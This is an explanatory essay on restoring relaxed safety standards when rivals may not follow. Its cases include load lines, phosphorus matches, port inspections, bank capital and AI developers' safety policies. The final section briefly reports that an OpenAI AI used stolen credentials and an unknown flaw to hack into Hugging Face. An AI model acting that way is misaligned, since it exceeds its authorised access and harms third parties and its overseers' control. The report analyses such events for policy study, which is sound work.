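Britain made load marks compulsory in 1876 after a campaign by the MP Samuel Plimsoll. Other maritime countries followed, but the United States didn't pass a load line law for its ships in foreign trade until 1929. A July 1931 magazine article in the digital archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes said that unmarked American ships had used foreign ports "under sufferance", meaning that foreign officials had tolerated the missing mark.

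An international agreement took much longer. Marine Review, an American shipping magazine, reported that Britain appointed a committee in 1913 to prepare for a conference on load lines. According to a British note of December 1929, published by the U.S. State Department, governments could not bring a 1914 treaty on safety at sea into effect, and they put off the load line talks as well. They could return to the subject after agreeing on a revised safety treaty in 1929. By then a British expert committee had spent two and a half years reviewing the rules, so Britain could offer detailed proposals.

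The London conference produced the International Load Lines Convention on 5 July 1930, and the US Senate approved it the following February. The convention applied to ships of the ratifying countries on international voyages. According to the 1931 article, it would increase safety "with no economic disadvantage".

Maritime History of the Great Lakes' *Increased Safety Assured By New Load Line*, an article from later that year, reported the argument of A. J. Tyrer, the US Commissioner of Navigation, that a load line law would protect careful operators from "unfair competition". Tyrer also pointed out that the 1929 act had allowed the United States to apply the convention's main provisions promptly. Congress had thus passed the law before the country joined the treaty, the reverse of what France proposed on working hours, so foreign governments could judge American intentions from the statute.

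### Loading deeper during the war

By the summer of 1941 the countries fighting Germany were desperately short of ships. Hongkong Telegraph (1941), relaying a report from *The Times* of London, described a British decision to let some "open shelter-deck" cargo ships, which have an extra enclosed deck above the main one, sit up to 12 inches deeper. Owners had to close up the shelter deck, and the Ministry of Shipping would allow this only where the ship's structure could bear the deeper loading. The ministry consulted the registration societies, private bodies whose surveyors judge whether ships are sound. In August an MP still said the public was anxious about the Plimsoll line, and a minister assured him that the arrangements took full account of the crews' safety (Hansard, 1941).

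Loading a ship one foot deeper can add hundreds of tons of cargo. Suppose a ship is 400 feet long and 55 feet wide, and its outline at the waterline covers 80% of that rectangle, or 17,600 square feet. When it sinks one foot deeper, it displaces another 17,600 cubic feet of seawater. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so the ship can carry roughly 500 more tons. If it normally carries 8,000 tons, 16 such ships loaded a foot deeper can carry as much as 17 did before.

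The United States was also short of shipping. According to the United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended October 25, 1941* (1941), the country had transferred more than two million tons of shipping to the Army, the Navy and foreign registry, while its factories needed more imported materials. The government had already allowed deeper loading on coastal voyages by changing its own regulations, but it couldn't lawfully do the same for foreign voyages because the convention bound American ships on those routes.

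According to the U.S. State Department's *Suspension of the Load Line Convention for the duration of the emergency*, a list of diplomatic papers, the department began exchanging telegrams with its ambassador in London about suspending the convention on 10 July. It also consulted eight American republics that belonged to the treaty, including Argentina, Brazil and Panama, and all eight agreed. On 9 August President Roosevelt proclaimed that the convention no longer bound the United States "for the duration of the present emergency".

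Francis Biddle, the Acting Attorney General, made the legal argument. He relied on the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing as they are"), under which a treaty ceases to bind when the basic conditions behind it have essentially changed. Biddle told Roosevelt that a state harmed by such a change had an unquestioned right to suspend the treaty. Roosevelt's proclamation also cited "partial and imperfect enforcement of the Convention", so he was partly using other countries' conduct to justify his own relaxation.

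*The Attorney General Invokes Rebus Sic Stantibus* (1942), an editorial comment published by the American Society of International Law, harshly criticized Biddle's reasoning. It argued that lawyers usually regard the doctrine as a ground for ending a treaty, not suspending one, and that one of Biddle's own authorities required the consent of every interested party or a tribunal's decision. The consent of eight republics didn't show that the United States had followed the convention's own procedure. Biddle had also cited an edition of a standard textbook that had not yet been published.

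The comment also questioned which shortage the suspension was meant to relieve. The government had lent American tankers to a service carrying oil up the east coast for onward shipment to Britain. If those tankers had been working in the coastal trade, the convention had never applied to their voyages. In October, two months after the suspension, the British returned 40 tankers. This suggests that a government in an emergency can fairly easily find a legal reason to relax a treaty standard, especially when its allies don't object.

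President Truman revoked the suspension on 21 December 1945, with effect from 1 January 1946, saying it was no longer "necessary or desirable" (Truman, 1945). The U.S. Coast Guard (1946) cancelled its emergency rules for deeper loading on foreign voyages from the same day. The relaxed standard had lasted nearly four years and five months. Unlike the promises on working hours, Truman's revocation was not conditional on what other countries did.

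### Testing the explanations

The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but they count against some plausible ones, including the number of countries. Only five ministers met in London to discuss working hours, and France was waiting for two other countries, yet the treaty stalled. The load line conference involved about six times as many governments. A small group is easier to assemble, but any member can block the treaty if each one's promise depends on all the others.

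The load line suspension didn't expire on a set date either, because Roosevelt hadn't given it one. Truman had to decide that it was no longer useful, and he could have waited. The end of the war made his decision easier. Submarines were no longer sinking ships and military demand was falling, so the country had less need to squeeze extra cargo into each ship. Peace didn't remove the temptation to work longer hours in the same way, since a cotton mill can profit from a longer week at any time.

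Insurers may have to pay when an overloaded ship sinks, but the available evidence doesn't show that they pressed either government to return to the old line. The only related evidence is the British ministry's consultation with the registration societies, which concerned how to load ships deeper.

The ease of checking a ship's load is a better supported explanation. A port official can see from the quay, before the ship leaves, whether the water covers the mark. Shaw travelled to eastern France to check working hours at mills in the Vosges, and his word still didn't settle the argument in London. Much of the British debate was about whether other governments would interpret and enforce the hours convention in the same way. Some of that concern may have been an excuse, but the excuse would have been harder to sustain if officials could have checked foreign working hours at a British port.

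Making a rule easy to check does not ensure that it is followed, though. Roosevelt complained that a rule anyone on a quay could check was imperfectly enforced, and no inspection could have held the United States to the convention once its government had decided to suspend it. The suspension covered American ports and waters as well as American ships, so it presumably relaxed the rule for foreign ships loading there too. If so, revoking it would also have restored the limit for some competitors.

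The biggest difference is that the load line treaty already bound the important rivals before the emergency. When Truman wanted the standard back, he didn't have to negotiate a text or persuade Congress to pass a law. The marks, surveyors and ordinary regulations had existed for a decade. The other members also remained formally bound by the convention, so the United States was rejoining a group instead of going first, although Britain had allowed deeper loading as well.

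The hours convention was also in force for the countries that had ratified it, but that wasn't enough because France, Germany and Britain had not bound themselves to one another. If a load line conference had opened in 1946, when every owner was used to deeper loading, it might have faced the same difficulties over meaning and timing that stalled the hours treaty.

Wartime control of shipping may have mattered just as much. The Hongkong Telegraph's report stressed that British owners could gain nothing from the extra cargo, because the government paid them a fixed monthly hire for their ships. In the United States, the Maritime Commission began controlling freight rates in 1941, and the government later took over operation of the merchant fleet. According to the War Shipping Administration's *The United States Merchant Marine at War*, dated January 1946, the government was still running that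 fleet but would soon return the ships to their owners. The Allies' shared pool of shipping was due to dissolve in March.

The old load line therefore returned while the American government still controlled the ships and private owners had little to lose. If Truman had waited until summer, he would have been asking companies in open competition to give up cargo they were already being paid to carry.

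## Applying the stricter rule to foreign competitors: matches, ships and banks

A treaty doesn't bind countries that refuse to sign it, but a government can still hold foreign firms to its own rule when they sell goods, dock ships or lend money in its territory. Domestic firms then stop losing customers at home to foreign firms that follow a relaxed standard, and the government can restore the stricter rule without waiting for other countries to act.

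Applying the rule to imports protects firms only in their home market. Suppose a factory sells 70% of its output at home and 30% in countries without the rule. A ban on imports that don't comply would keep cheaper rivals out of its home market, but the factory would still have higher costs than its rivals abroad. In the invented industry used earlier to explain Schelling's curves, the ban would lower *G*, the value of the business that relaxed firms can take from strict ones. If the strict firms export little, that might be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

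Foreign firms will change their practices only if their sales in the market earn more than compliance costs. If meeting the rule costs a foreign firm $2 million a year, it will comply to keep sales that earn it $10 million, but it will pull out if they earn $1 million. Either way, it can no longer undercut home firms. But if it leaves, the country loses a supplier, and the workers in the foreign factory gain nothing from the rule.

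Officials also have to be able to check what a foreign competitor did, which is why Vogel's California effect seems to work better for products than for working conditions. Matches were unusual because the poison that harmed the workers was still in the match heads when they reached customs.

### A Swiss ban, its repeal and its return

Most nineteenth-century matches contained white phosphorus (also called yellow phosphorus), which let people strike them on any rough surface. Its fumes gave match workers phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone rots. Surgeons often had to cut the bone out, and some patients died. Egli (2025), in *The dark history of Frutigen's match factories*, reports that doctors documented more than 100 cases between 1850 and 1900 around Frutigen, a poor area near Bern that supplied about half of Switzerland's matches. The area's factories employed about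 200 people, so a worker's risk of developing the disease was more than 1% a year.

In December 1879 the Swiss parliament banned the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. *Der Kampf gegen die Phosphornekrose in den Zündholzfabriken der Schweiz* (Wegmann, 1938), a history by a former federal factory inspector, reprints the law. The law failed even though it held foreign makers to the same rule as Swiss ones.

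Customers disliked the legal alternative, Swedish safety matches, because they cost more and lit only on a prepared surface. Only one small firm among Switzerland's 26 match factories had been making them. People wanted a match that lit anywhere, but few manufacturers knew how to make one without white phosphorus. Self-styled chemists travelled the country selling recipes, and some of the resulting matches were so explosive that a railway company complained about fires in transit.

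Other manufacturers went on using white phosphorus in secret, often in people's homes, while smugglers brought in foreign matches. Smugglers and shopkeepers risked a fine of no more than 100 francs. Swiss manufacturers who obeyed the law therefore still had rivals working under the relaxed standard. According to Wegmann, health conditions in the factories got worse, and manufacturers hid cases of illness.

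In October 1881 manufacturers met in Frutigen and asked for permission to use white phosphorus again. They also asked for a higher duty on imported matches, so they were worried about foreign competition even with the import ban in force. A government commission advised against agreeing. It reported that workers didn't want the phosphorus back and that the manufacturers who did had made large profits from illegal matches. Parliament repealed the ban anyway in June 1882, and the repeal took effect that October, about 21 months after the ban had begun.

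Egli attributes the repeal mainly to pressure from Frutigen. Wegmann blames the government's failure to offer the public a cheap, safe match that lit anywhere. Bolliger (2010), in *Kein Staatsmonopol gegen die Gefahren des gelben Phosphors*, similarly points to smuggling, secret production and dangerous substitutes. These explanations are compatible, since the manufacturers would have found it harder to win repeal if their customers had been happy with the new matches.

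The relaxed standard then lasted for more than 17 years. Factory inspectors recommended another ban in 1886, and the government later proposed a state monopoly on matches, which would have ended competition among Swiss manufacturers. Voters rejected the monopoly in September 1895, with 43.2% in favour. Parliament passed a new ban in November 1898. The table gives the dates when each part of the two bans took effect, according to Wegmann.

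| Activity | Ban passed in 1879 | Ban passed in 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| Import | 1 January 1881 | 1 June 1899 |
| Manufacture | 1 January 1881 | 1 April 1900 |
| Sale | 1 July 1881 | 1 January 1901 |
| Export | Not mentioned | 1 January 1901 |

(Egli dates the final ban to 1 July 1900, which differs from all of Wegmann's dates.) Under the new schedule, foreign matches disappeared from the legal market ten months before Swiss factories had to stop using white phosphorus. Swiss manufacturers could use that time to change over without competing against legal imports made with white phosphorus.

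The 1898 law also made secret production harder. Anyone who wanted to make matches needed a licence, and every package had to carry the maker's name or trademark. The government restricted imports of white phosphorus, and customs officers had to tell the canton about each shipment they let through, which made monitoring easier than searching farmhouses for matches.

These controls may have mattered as much as a better product. By 1898 France had a safer strike-anywhere match, made with phosphorus sesquisulphide, but the Swiss authorities were slow to accept it. A commission examined 25 recipes from 17 firms and at first recommended none. In 1900 the canton of Bern refused a local firm's request to try the French recipe, and that October, with the ban on manufacture already in force, the factory inspectors still objected to an improved version. Egli writes that Frutigen had no new cases of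 phosphorus necrosis after the ban, though some factory owners gave up because the new matches were harder and more expensive to make.

### The Bern Convention and the export trade

A country could ban the sale of white-phosphorus matches at home and still let its factories make them for export. Larson's *Match Industry* says Sweden banned their sale from July 1901, but the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, confirmed in Hansard (1908) that Sweden and Norway both still allowed manufacture for export. Swedish households were protected from the poison and exporters kept their foreign business, but the workers who filled the export orders still breathed the fumes.

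Exports also made Britain reluctant to act alone. Wood (1902), in *Report on the Manufacture of Matches*, argued that a British ban was not desirable "unless by international arrangement". British manufacturers sold many matches in the tropics, where safety matches were said to deteriorate, so a foreign rival still selling the old kind could have taken those orders.

Yet Bryant and May, one of the largest British firms, had already switched. Its managing director wrote in 1901 that the firm had used no white phosphorus for nearly ten months and was satisfied with its new strike-anywhere match. At the beginning of that year, 15 of Britain's 24 match factories still used white phosphorus and three had given it up. Wood thought that strict factory rules had encouraged the search for a substitute. Bryant and May also had a poor safety record to repair, since its factory accounted for about half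 of the 105 poisonings recorded in Britain between 1880 and 1900. Its example suggests that a large firm with a good substitute could switch before its competitors. Smaller firms could not simply copy it, because manufacturers treated their new recipes as trade secrets.

An international agreement reached at a conference in Bern on 26 September 1906 required its members to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white-phosphorus matches. The ban on manufacture protected workers, including those making matches for export, and the ban on imports protected manufacturers who complied. France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed. Britain declined, and Gladstone told MPs that the reasons were too long to give in an answer (Hansard, 1906).

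The import ban put pressure on countries outside the agreement. If a manufacturer sold equal amounts in ten countries and seven of them joined, it would have to stop using white phosphorus or give up 70% of its sales. Each new member would increase the sales lost by staying out. Britain reversed its position within about two years. In December 1908 it passed a law banning the manufacture and import of white phosphorus matches from 1910, and notified the Swiss government that it was joining the convention, as correspondence published by the FCDO (1909) records. Pressure on exports may have contributed, but Andrews (1910), in *Phosphorus Poisoning in the Match Industry in the United States*, gives a domestic reason: ten years of strict regulation had not eliminated the disease.

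The convention put much less pressure on the United States. American manufacturers exported only about 1% of what they made, so they lost little when European countries closed their markets. Imports were small too, at about $200,000 a year against domestic production of $5.6 million. An American manufacturer that gave up white phosphorus risked being undercut mainly by other American manufacturers.

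Andrews describes a company that put thousands of boxes of harmless strike-anywhere matches on the market, labelled as containing no phosphorus. Customers didn't know phosphorus was dangerous and wouldn't pay slightly more, so the company dropped the product. Its president put the additional expense at less than 5%, but if match buyers were as quick to switch as the customers in the Clean Air Act model, a 5% higher price would reduce unit sales by about 18%.

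The company that owned the American patent on the French compound offered to let its competitors use the compound on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers said they would be glad to obey a uniform law. The patent owner might have profited from licence fees, but the other two had no such motive and would have had to change their product. This is close to what one would expect from firms that want a stricter rule but can't afford to adopt it alone. In 1912 Congress imposed a tax on each box of white phosphorus matches, high enough to make them unprofitable for every manufacturer.

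In 1895, Belgian manufacturers said they would accept a ban on white phosphorus as soon as other countries adopted one. Yet Belgium joined the Bern Convention only in December 1922, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. Its obligations took effect five years later, as they did for other late members such as Canada and Australia. Workers in a Belgian factory that still used white phosphorus could have been exposed to it for three decades after their employers first said they would accept a ban.

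The convention spread well beyond Europe. New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that ten countries had ratified it before the First World War. Another 13, including China, India and Japan, followed after the Washington labour conference of 1919 recommended it. The same conference adopted the convention on working hours that later stalled, but compliance with the match convention was easier to check because a government could have a chemist examine foreign matches at home.

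### Inspecting foreign ships in port

The safety rules for a ship depend largely on its flag. A ship registered in Norway is under Norwegian law on the high seas, even if it never visits Norway. Some owners choose a flag of convenience, the flag of a country with which they have little other connection, because its fees, taxes or rules suit them better. An owner can change a ship's flag far more easily than a paper company can move a mill. A country that restores a strict rule only for ships under its own flag may therefore lose some of them to other flags.

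A port can apply the rule to ships under any flag. In 1978 several European maritime authorities agreed in The Hague to inspect visiting ships, mainly for their crews' living and working conditions. That March, just before the agreement was due to take effect, the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled its oil. The public outcry led governments to write a broader agreement, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a history from the ports' international association, IAPH. Fourteen European countries signed the new memorandum in Paris in January 1982, extending inspections to cover safety at sea and pollution as well as conditions for crews.

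The memorandum committed each port authority to enforcing international treaties that were already in force and that its own country had joined, without adding a new safety standard. This could have rewarded countries for staying out of those treaties, since inspectors would have had no obligations to enforce on their ships. Section 2.4, in the text reproduced by the University of Oregon, prevents that by requiring "no more favourable treatment" for ships whose flag state has not joined. If a treaty requires lifeboats, an inspector in Rotterdam can demand them even on a ship whose flag state never joined the treaty.

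Ports also compete, so they had a reason to act together. A shipping company that dislikes the inspections in one port may be able to unload at another down the coast and send the goods on by road. The signatories therefore adopted a common target of inspecting 25% of visiting ships. In 1984 a British MP asked, in Hansard's *Defective ships*, how far each of the 14 countries had met it. A shared target keeps a port from attracting business by doing no inspections, but it doesn't ensure that inspectors are equally strict.

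Even a 25% inspection rate can deter an owner if failing an inspection is expensive enough. Suppose an owner saves $50,000 a year by putting off repairs, and inspectors have a one-in-four chance of finding the defects and detaining the ship. The saving is worth the risk unless detention costs more than $200,000. If the ship earns $20,000 a day, inspectors would have to hold it for more than ten days to deter the owner. If they were certain to catch the ship, three days would be enough.

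It therefore makes sense to concentrate on the ships most likely to be unsafe, as the agreement increasingly does. A later text, published as the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), includes provisions on selecting ships by risk profile. The current agreement requires authorities to inspect every foreign ship in the top category, "Priority I", according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. The agreement now has 27 members, including Canada, although Russia is suspended.

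These duties are not evidence that the system prevents accidents. Detentions could rise because more ships were unsafe or because inspectors had become stricter, and losses at sea also depend on weather and navigation equipment. Some owners may send their worst ships to regions with weaker inspections. European firms would still gain some protection from unsafe competitors on routes to Europe, but the crews of the relocated ships would be no safer.

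Port inspection also can't restore a rule if the port's own government has relaxed it too. Britain, for example, had already relaxed its load line rules when the United States suspended the load line convention in 1941.

### Bank capital that follows the borrower

The stricter rule is harder to apply to foreign banks because loans don't pass through customs. A bank can lend to a company in another country while following its home country's capital rules. Capital is the money a bank has from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than the bank pays on borrowed money, so requiring more capital makes lending more expensive.

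Supervisors have nevertheless found a way to apply one kind of capital rule to foreign lenders. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that a country can require when lending is growing dangerously fast and release in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting off credit. A bank whose capital falls into its buffers can pay out only part of its earnings. In an example from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that sets international banking standards, a bank just short of its full requirement may distribute up to 60% of its earnings.

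The committee, known as the Basel Committee, ties the buffer to the place where the bank lends. BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* defines a bank's buffer as the weighted average of the rates in the countries where it has credit exposures. If a bank has 40% of its lending in a country with a 2% buffer and 60% where the buffer is zero, it needs

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 0% = 0.8%.

On €100 billion of equally risky loans, that is €800 million. The bank needs the same amount whether its head office is in the strict country, the relaxed one or a third country that takes part. Under this arrangement, called reciprocity, a bank's home supervisor applies another country's stricter rule to the loans the bank makes there.

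Without reciprocity, the strict country's banks would have to hold that €800 million against €40 billion of local loans, while a foreign competitor with the same loans would hold no extra capital. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and the bank could otherwise borrow the money at 4%, the extra capital costs €48 million a year, or 0.12% of the amount lent. The difference is small, but a large company choosing between similar loan offers might notice it.

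Reciprocity makes it easier for one country to restore a buffer alone after an emergency, because doing so doesn't put its banks at a disadvantage to foreign banks. Suppose two neighbouring countries each require a 2% buffer, and both cut it to zero during a crisis. The first later returns to 2% while the second waits. All participating banks then need the extra capital for loans in the first country, so its own banks don't lose local borrowers to banks from the second. They also face no disadvantage when they lend in the second country, where the rate is still zero for every bank.

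Borrowers still bear part of the cost. If banks pass on the 0.12%, a manufacturer in the first country pays slightly more interest than a competitor in a neighboring country. It might also borrow from an investment fund, which doesn't have to hold bank capital.

The European Union has written reciprocity into law. Its *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) uses the weighted average to set each bank's rate. Member states must automatically apply one another's buffers up to 2.5%, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reciprocation of Macro-prudential Measures*. A country that set its buffer at 3% could therefore count on banks from other member states to match only 2.5%, and its own banks might have to hold the last half point alone. Reciprocity is voluntary for various other measures.

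Some countries now keep a positive buffer even when credit growth is normal, so that they can release it if a crisis comes without warning. A Basel Committee report found that authorities in these countries considered the buffers helpful in sudden shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Such a buffer is a safety rule designed to be relaxed temporarily. The formula for applying it to foreign banks stays in place while the rate is zero, so a government can restore the rate without first negotiating with other countries.

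### Europe's trading rules wait for Washington

Reciprocity works for loans partly because each borrower is in a particular country. Shares, bonds and derivatives are harder to assign to one country. A European pension fund can buy a derivative from a bank in Paris or New York, and each bank's capital requirement depends mainly on the rules that bank is under. If the Paris bank must hold more capital, it may have to charge more for the same product.

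The Basel Committee has tried to prevent this with common standards for the assets that banks hold for trading. After the 2008 financial crisis showed that many banks had too little capital to cover trading losses, it spent years on the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book and agreed on final standards in January 2019. Members were supposed to apply them from January 2022, but moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic.

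These rules are new, so a country that delays them keeps an older, weaker rule in place and doesn't restore anything. But its banks face the same competitive problem as a firm restoring an old standard alone, and the European Union has been unusually open about basing its timetable on that problem.

EU law set 1 January 2025 as the starting date for the rules, but allowed the European Commission to postpone them by up to two years, or amend them for up to three, if other countries departed significantly from the standards. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), the Commission moved the date to 2026 in July 2024, mainly because the United States had not made clear when or how it would apply the standards. In June 2025 it moved the date again, to 2027. The European Commission (2025) said in a notice that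 it wanted to avoid penalising European banks that compete internationally.

That left it with no power to postpone further. By then Britain planned to apply the standard method in 2027 and to let banks use their own risk models under the new rules from 2028. American regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026, but it had no clear starting date and differed from the Basel standards in places.

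On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a different kind of relief. European banks would begin using the new calculations in January 2027, but a bank whose capital requirement rose could apply a multiplier to cancel the increase until the end of 2029. Suppose a bank needs €1 billion of capital for its trading under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones. A multiplier of 0.8 brings the requirement back to €1 billion.

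The Commission also loosened some of the calculations. For example, banks that use their own models are supposed to pass a regular test of how well those models explain their actual profits and losses. Until 2030, failing the test would not affect a bank's capital requirement. The Commission said that banks sometimes failed even when their models were sound, and that other countries had also treated the test as a monitoring tool.

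The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby for large banks, welcomed the decision and said that the multiplier "effectively offsets increases" in capital requirements (AFME, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had three months to object and could extend that by another three, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. If the relief runs its course, European banks whose requirements rise will feel the full effect in 2030, eight years after the date first agreed in Basel.

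The EU's condition was better designed than Baldwin's promise on the hours convention because the law limited each kind of delay, so the Commission could not postpone the rules indefinitely. But the deadline was still weak. When the two years ran out, the Commission could formally meet it and use another power to cancel most of the rules' effect, removing the cost that had made it hesitate.

Part of that cost came from the waiting itself. Banks that use their own models need price data for each risk they model, and they must hold more capital for risks without enough data. Outside companies could pool and sell this data, but the Commission reported that they had developed few such services because so few banks worldwide had adopted the new models. An early adopter therefore faces higher costs than it would if its rivals moved too, which makes the situation more like an assurance game.

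Canada and Japan showed that it was possible to go ahead without waiting for the United States. Any trading business their banks lost to American competitors would be a better guide to the size of the penalty than the predictions of European banks that wanted a delay. The result might still not apply to the EU, whose largest banks may compete more directly with Wall Street.

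## AI companies' safety commitments and the pauses of 2026

Governments wrote the rules on drivers' hours, load lines and white phosphorus, but frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have largely written their own safety rules. A developer may publish a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it intends to have ready before a model acquires them.

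The parallel with an emergency waiver is loose. The companies weakened their own policies and gave competition as a reason. No war or pandemic forced the changes, and no regulator suspended the policies. FMCSA could end the truckers' waiver for every carrier at the same time, but nobody can restore stricter voluntary policies at every AI company at once. A developer that wants to return to a stricter standard still faces the risk that its rivals may not follow.

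### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

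Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

The lists differ little for less dangerous models. For example, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendation for models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The lists differ more for more dangerous models. If a model could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that using or stealing it would do little to help even a team backed by a powerful state cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical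 development work, test the model's behaviour, do ambitious security research, and publish risk reports for outside review. It could do all of this without meeting the standard it recommends.

An appendix describes when Anthropic will hold itself to stricter safety standards because of its competitors' position. A "highly capable" model here is roughly the research-automating model just described.

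| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
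| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to match strict competitors is a conditional commitment, meaning Anthropic adopts the stricter standard only if its rivals do. It has the same weaknesses as Britain's position on the hours convention, because every relevant rival has to be strict and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead lasts only as long as its lead, so a company three months ahead would be promising at most about three months of delay. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

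Anthropic's promise to delay developing a dangerous model when it is the leader doesn't apply if a rival will soon develop one as good or better, even if the rival hasn't released anything. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported a narrower exception, for cases where a competitor had already released such a model.

The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to justify its decisions by pointing to competitors without disclosing that it is doing so. If it judges the industry's risks to be high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors in a report approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body.

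Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the sentence also appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The sentence doesn't oblige the company to do anything, but it weakens the argument that the policy discourages a pause.

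Anthropic also redefined "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it saw or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automation. It would not consider the threshold met if AI tools only kept progress from slowing, however much work the tools were doing.

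### The reasons and the replies

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up its pledge before it had suffered the competitive harm it expected.

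Tech Trenches accepts the logic but notes that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped the pledge. The article doesn't claim that one caused the other. The timing is consistent with Anthropic dropping the pledge to protect its business, but its models and competitors also changed a great deal over the same period.

Another critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gave Anthropic credit in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* for announcing that it wouldn't keep its earlier promises. But he argued that people had relied on those promises and that breaking them would make future coordination harder. This matters especially if AI developers are in an assurance game, because rivals have less reason to trust a company's next promise after it has withdrawn one.

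A follow-up, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. It also points out that if the industry-wide measures are needed to keep AI safe, a company that does less is doing too little by its own account. Anthropic would presumably answer that doing its part would not make the world safe if others didn't do theirs.

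Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has allowed the company to weaken its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of them are strict, so a single lax company could both release Anthropic from its promise and allow OpenAI to loosen its rules. With four rivals that are each 80% likely to be strict, as in the earlier treaty example, there is a 59% chance that at least one is lax.

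### OpenAI slows down in August and shelves a model in September

Despite these exceptions, both companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI announced in July that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to hack into Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

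OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. Smaller training runs continued, but its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

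OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked tasks individually before letting them resume, and many were still waiting for more secure systems in mid-August. Under the new monitoring rules, staff are expected to halt an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

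Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers.

On 28 September, OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had failed internal safety evaluations, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. At its developer event the next day, it announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra at coding and professional tasks for a fifth of the token cost. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a new launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra.

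### Anthropic's delays from August to November

Anthropic was also holding back a model in August, with no plans to release it outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of the model's risks because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

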